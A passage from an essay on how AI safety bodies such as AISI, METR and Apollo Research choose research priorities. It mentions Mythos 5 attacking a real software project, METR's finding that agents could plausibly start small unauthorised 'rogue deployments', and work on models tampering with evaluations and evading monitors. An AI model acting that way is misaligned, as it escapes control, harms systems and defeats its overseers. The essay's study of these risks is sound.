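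A team shouldn't also use its reserve time for emergencies. When AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident, it committed several teams to the security work that followed, and a two-week reserve would not have covered that. An emergency is most likely to stop work that no decision-maker is waiting for, and that includes nearly all the work in the reserve. A team can partly protect the reserve by agreeing in a quiet month which full study it would drop first.

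### How AISI chose in late 2026

In its first year, AISI set priorities mainly by choosing which systems to test. It concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability, because it expected to learn the most from them about where AI was heading. This is a reasonable way to start when nearly every question is open, but it gives little guidance on whether to keep measuring a danger that several generations of models have already shown.

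By October 2026 AISI was describing its priorities in terms of missing protections, and it set out which new practices and controls it considered most urgent. It argued that rapid progress had outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during model development. Politics also influenced the timing, since the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised on 22 September that the UK would work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems.

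AISI's publications reflect the change. Between spring and late July, it published five pieces on how well various models could hack or how quickly they were improving at it. It then examined why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project in July. Its two biology studies of 26 October were about protections. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models works and does little other damage, but that further training might undo it. The other tested whether coding agents can rebuild a published biological AI tool from limited information, because if they can, restricting access to the original achieves less.

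None of the October studies retested whether an accepted danger exists, which is consistent with the allocation rule. But a list of publications is limited evidence of how a team divides its time. AISI's riskiest cyber work had been on hold until the end of September, and studies published in October reflect choices made months earlier.

The AI Security Institute's most influential product in November may have been a letter. AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated 29 November, and Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute believes, though it "remain[s] highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,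 calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also warned there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. At the same hearing, Burnham set out four principles, including independent checks on developers, and said he wanted an agreement among the G20 countries, whose summit he will host in 2027.

Burnham told the committee that his intervention came from conversations with other leaders and with the companies as well as from the letter, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. Still, the passages he quoted from the letter are a judgement drawn from existing evidence, and he was ready to act, so the chance of action in the earlier adjustment was close to one. When a decision-maker is paying that much attention, a week spent explaining old results could easily be worth more than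 a week spent producing new ones.

### How METR and Apollo Research choose

In late 2025 METR organised its work around three long-running programmes, which covered the industry's overall risk of losing control of AI systems, what models can do by themselves, and how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour. It told donors that each could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. Since the three problems differ, the equal sums look more like a judgement that all of them matter than a calculation of returns, though these were figures for donors and not a budget. METR also left room for unexpected high-priority projects, such as advising companies on their safety policies.

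METR changed direction quickly when a method became less useful. By February 2026, its tasks for measuring time horizons were nearly saturated, its trial with software developers had become unreliable, and it had begun work in two new areas. One is how models are likely to behave in practice, as opposed to what they are capable of. The other is whether they can tamper with evaluations, which affects almost everything else METR does. METR was unsure whether some of this work would succeed. For instance, it thought very realistic simulations might stop models from noticing they were in a test, but didn't know if anyone could build them.

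METR's risk assessment of four leading companies is a good example of a study near a threshold. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the coming months, so it makes sense to repeat the assessment periodically.

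In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But the two disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, because METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. More evidence about whether they had could change what Anthropic has to do, whereas confirming again that the risk was low in July would change very little.

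The British firm Apollo Research covers much less ground. The papers listed on its *Global Policy* page are mostly about losing control of AI systems and securing AI agents. But they are written for a wide range of readers, with pieces on the EU's AI Act, an American defence bill and a NIST consultation. A small organisation can apply one specialism to many decisions in this way, and it has to learn the subject only once.

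### One threat or many

Specialising saves set-up time. In the three-risk example, B and C together take 13 weeks and gain 9.28 units, or 0.71 a week. If they were similar enough to share three weeks of set-up, they would take ten weeks and gain 0.93 a week. Specialists also tend to know who makes the decisions in their field and who else is working in it, so they should be better at guessing influence and duplication.

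Covering many threats has a drawback that the formula leaves out. If five people each take one subject, nobody can check anybody else's work, and one resignation ends a fifth of the programme. But a team that studies only one threat will eventually run out of questions that could change a decision, and it will be the last to say so because its staff, equipment and reputation depend on the threat remaining an open question.

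Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to concentrate on what it alone can do and to avoid overstretching its technical staff. For example, they say it should avoid becoming a research funder. In a sense it already is one, since its Alignment Project had chosen 60 projects by February 2026, with £27 million from the institute and its partners. Grants let an institute cover questions that its own staff have no time for, though choosing and supervising the projects takes some staff time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose new work for AISI, including helping British testing firms grow and leading research on neglected subjects, which would draw on the same staff they want to protect.

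A team of five should probably limit its full studies to one or two threat models that others have neglected, whereas a national institute with a hundred technical staff and a government to advise has good reason to cover many. The small team should spend its reserve time on other threats, since its specialists will hear about most new dangers in their own field anyway. Once a year, it should also ask an outsider to review its ranking of threats, preferably someone whose job doesn't depend on which threat comes first.
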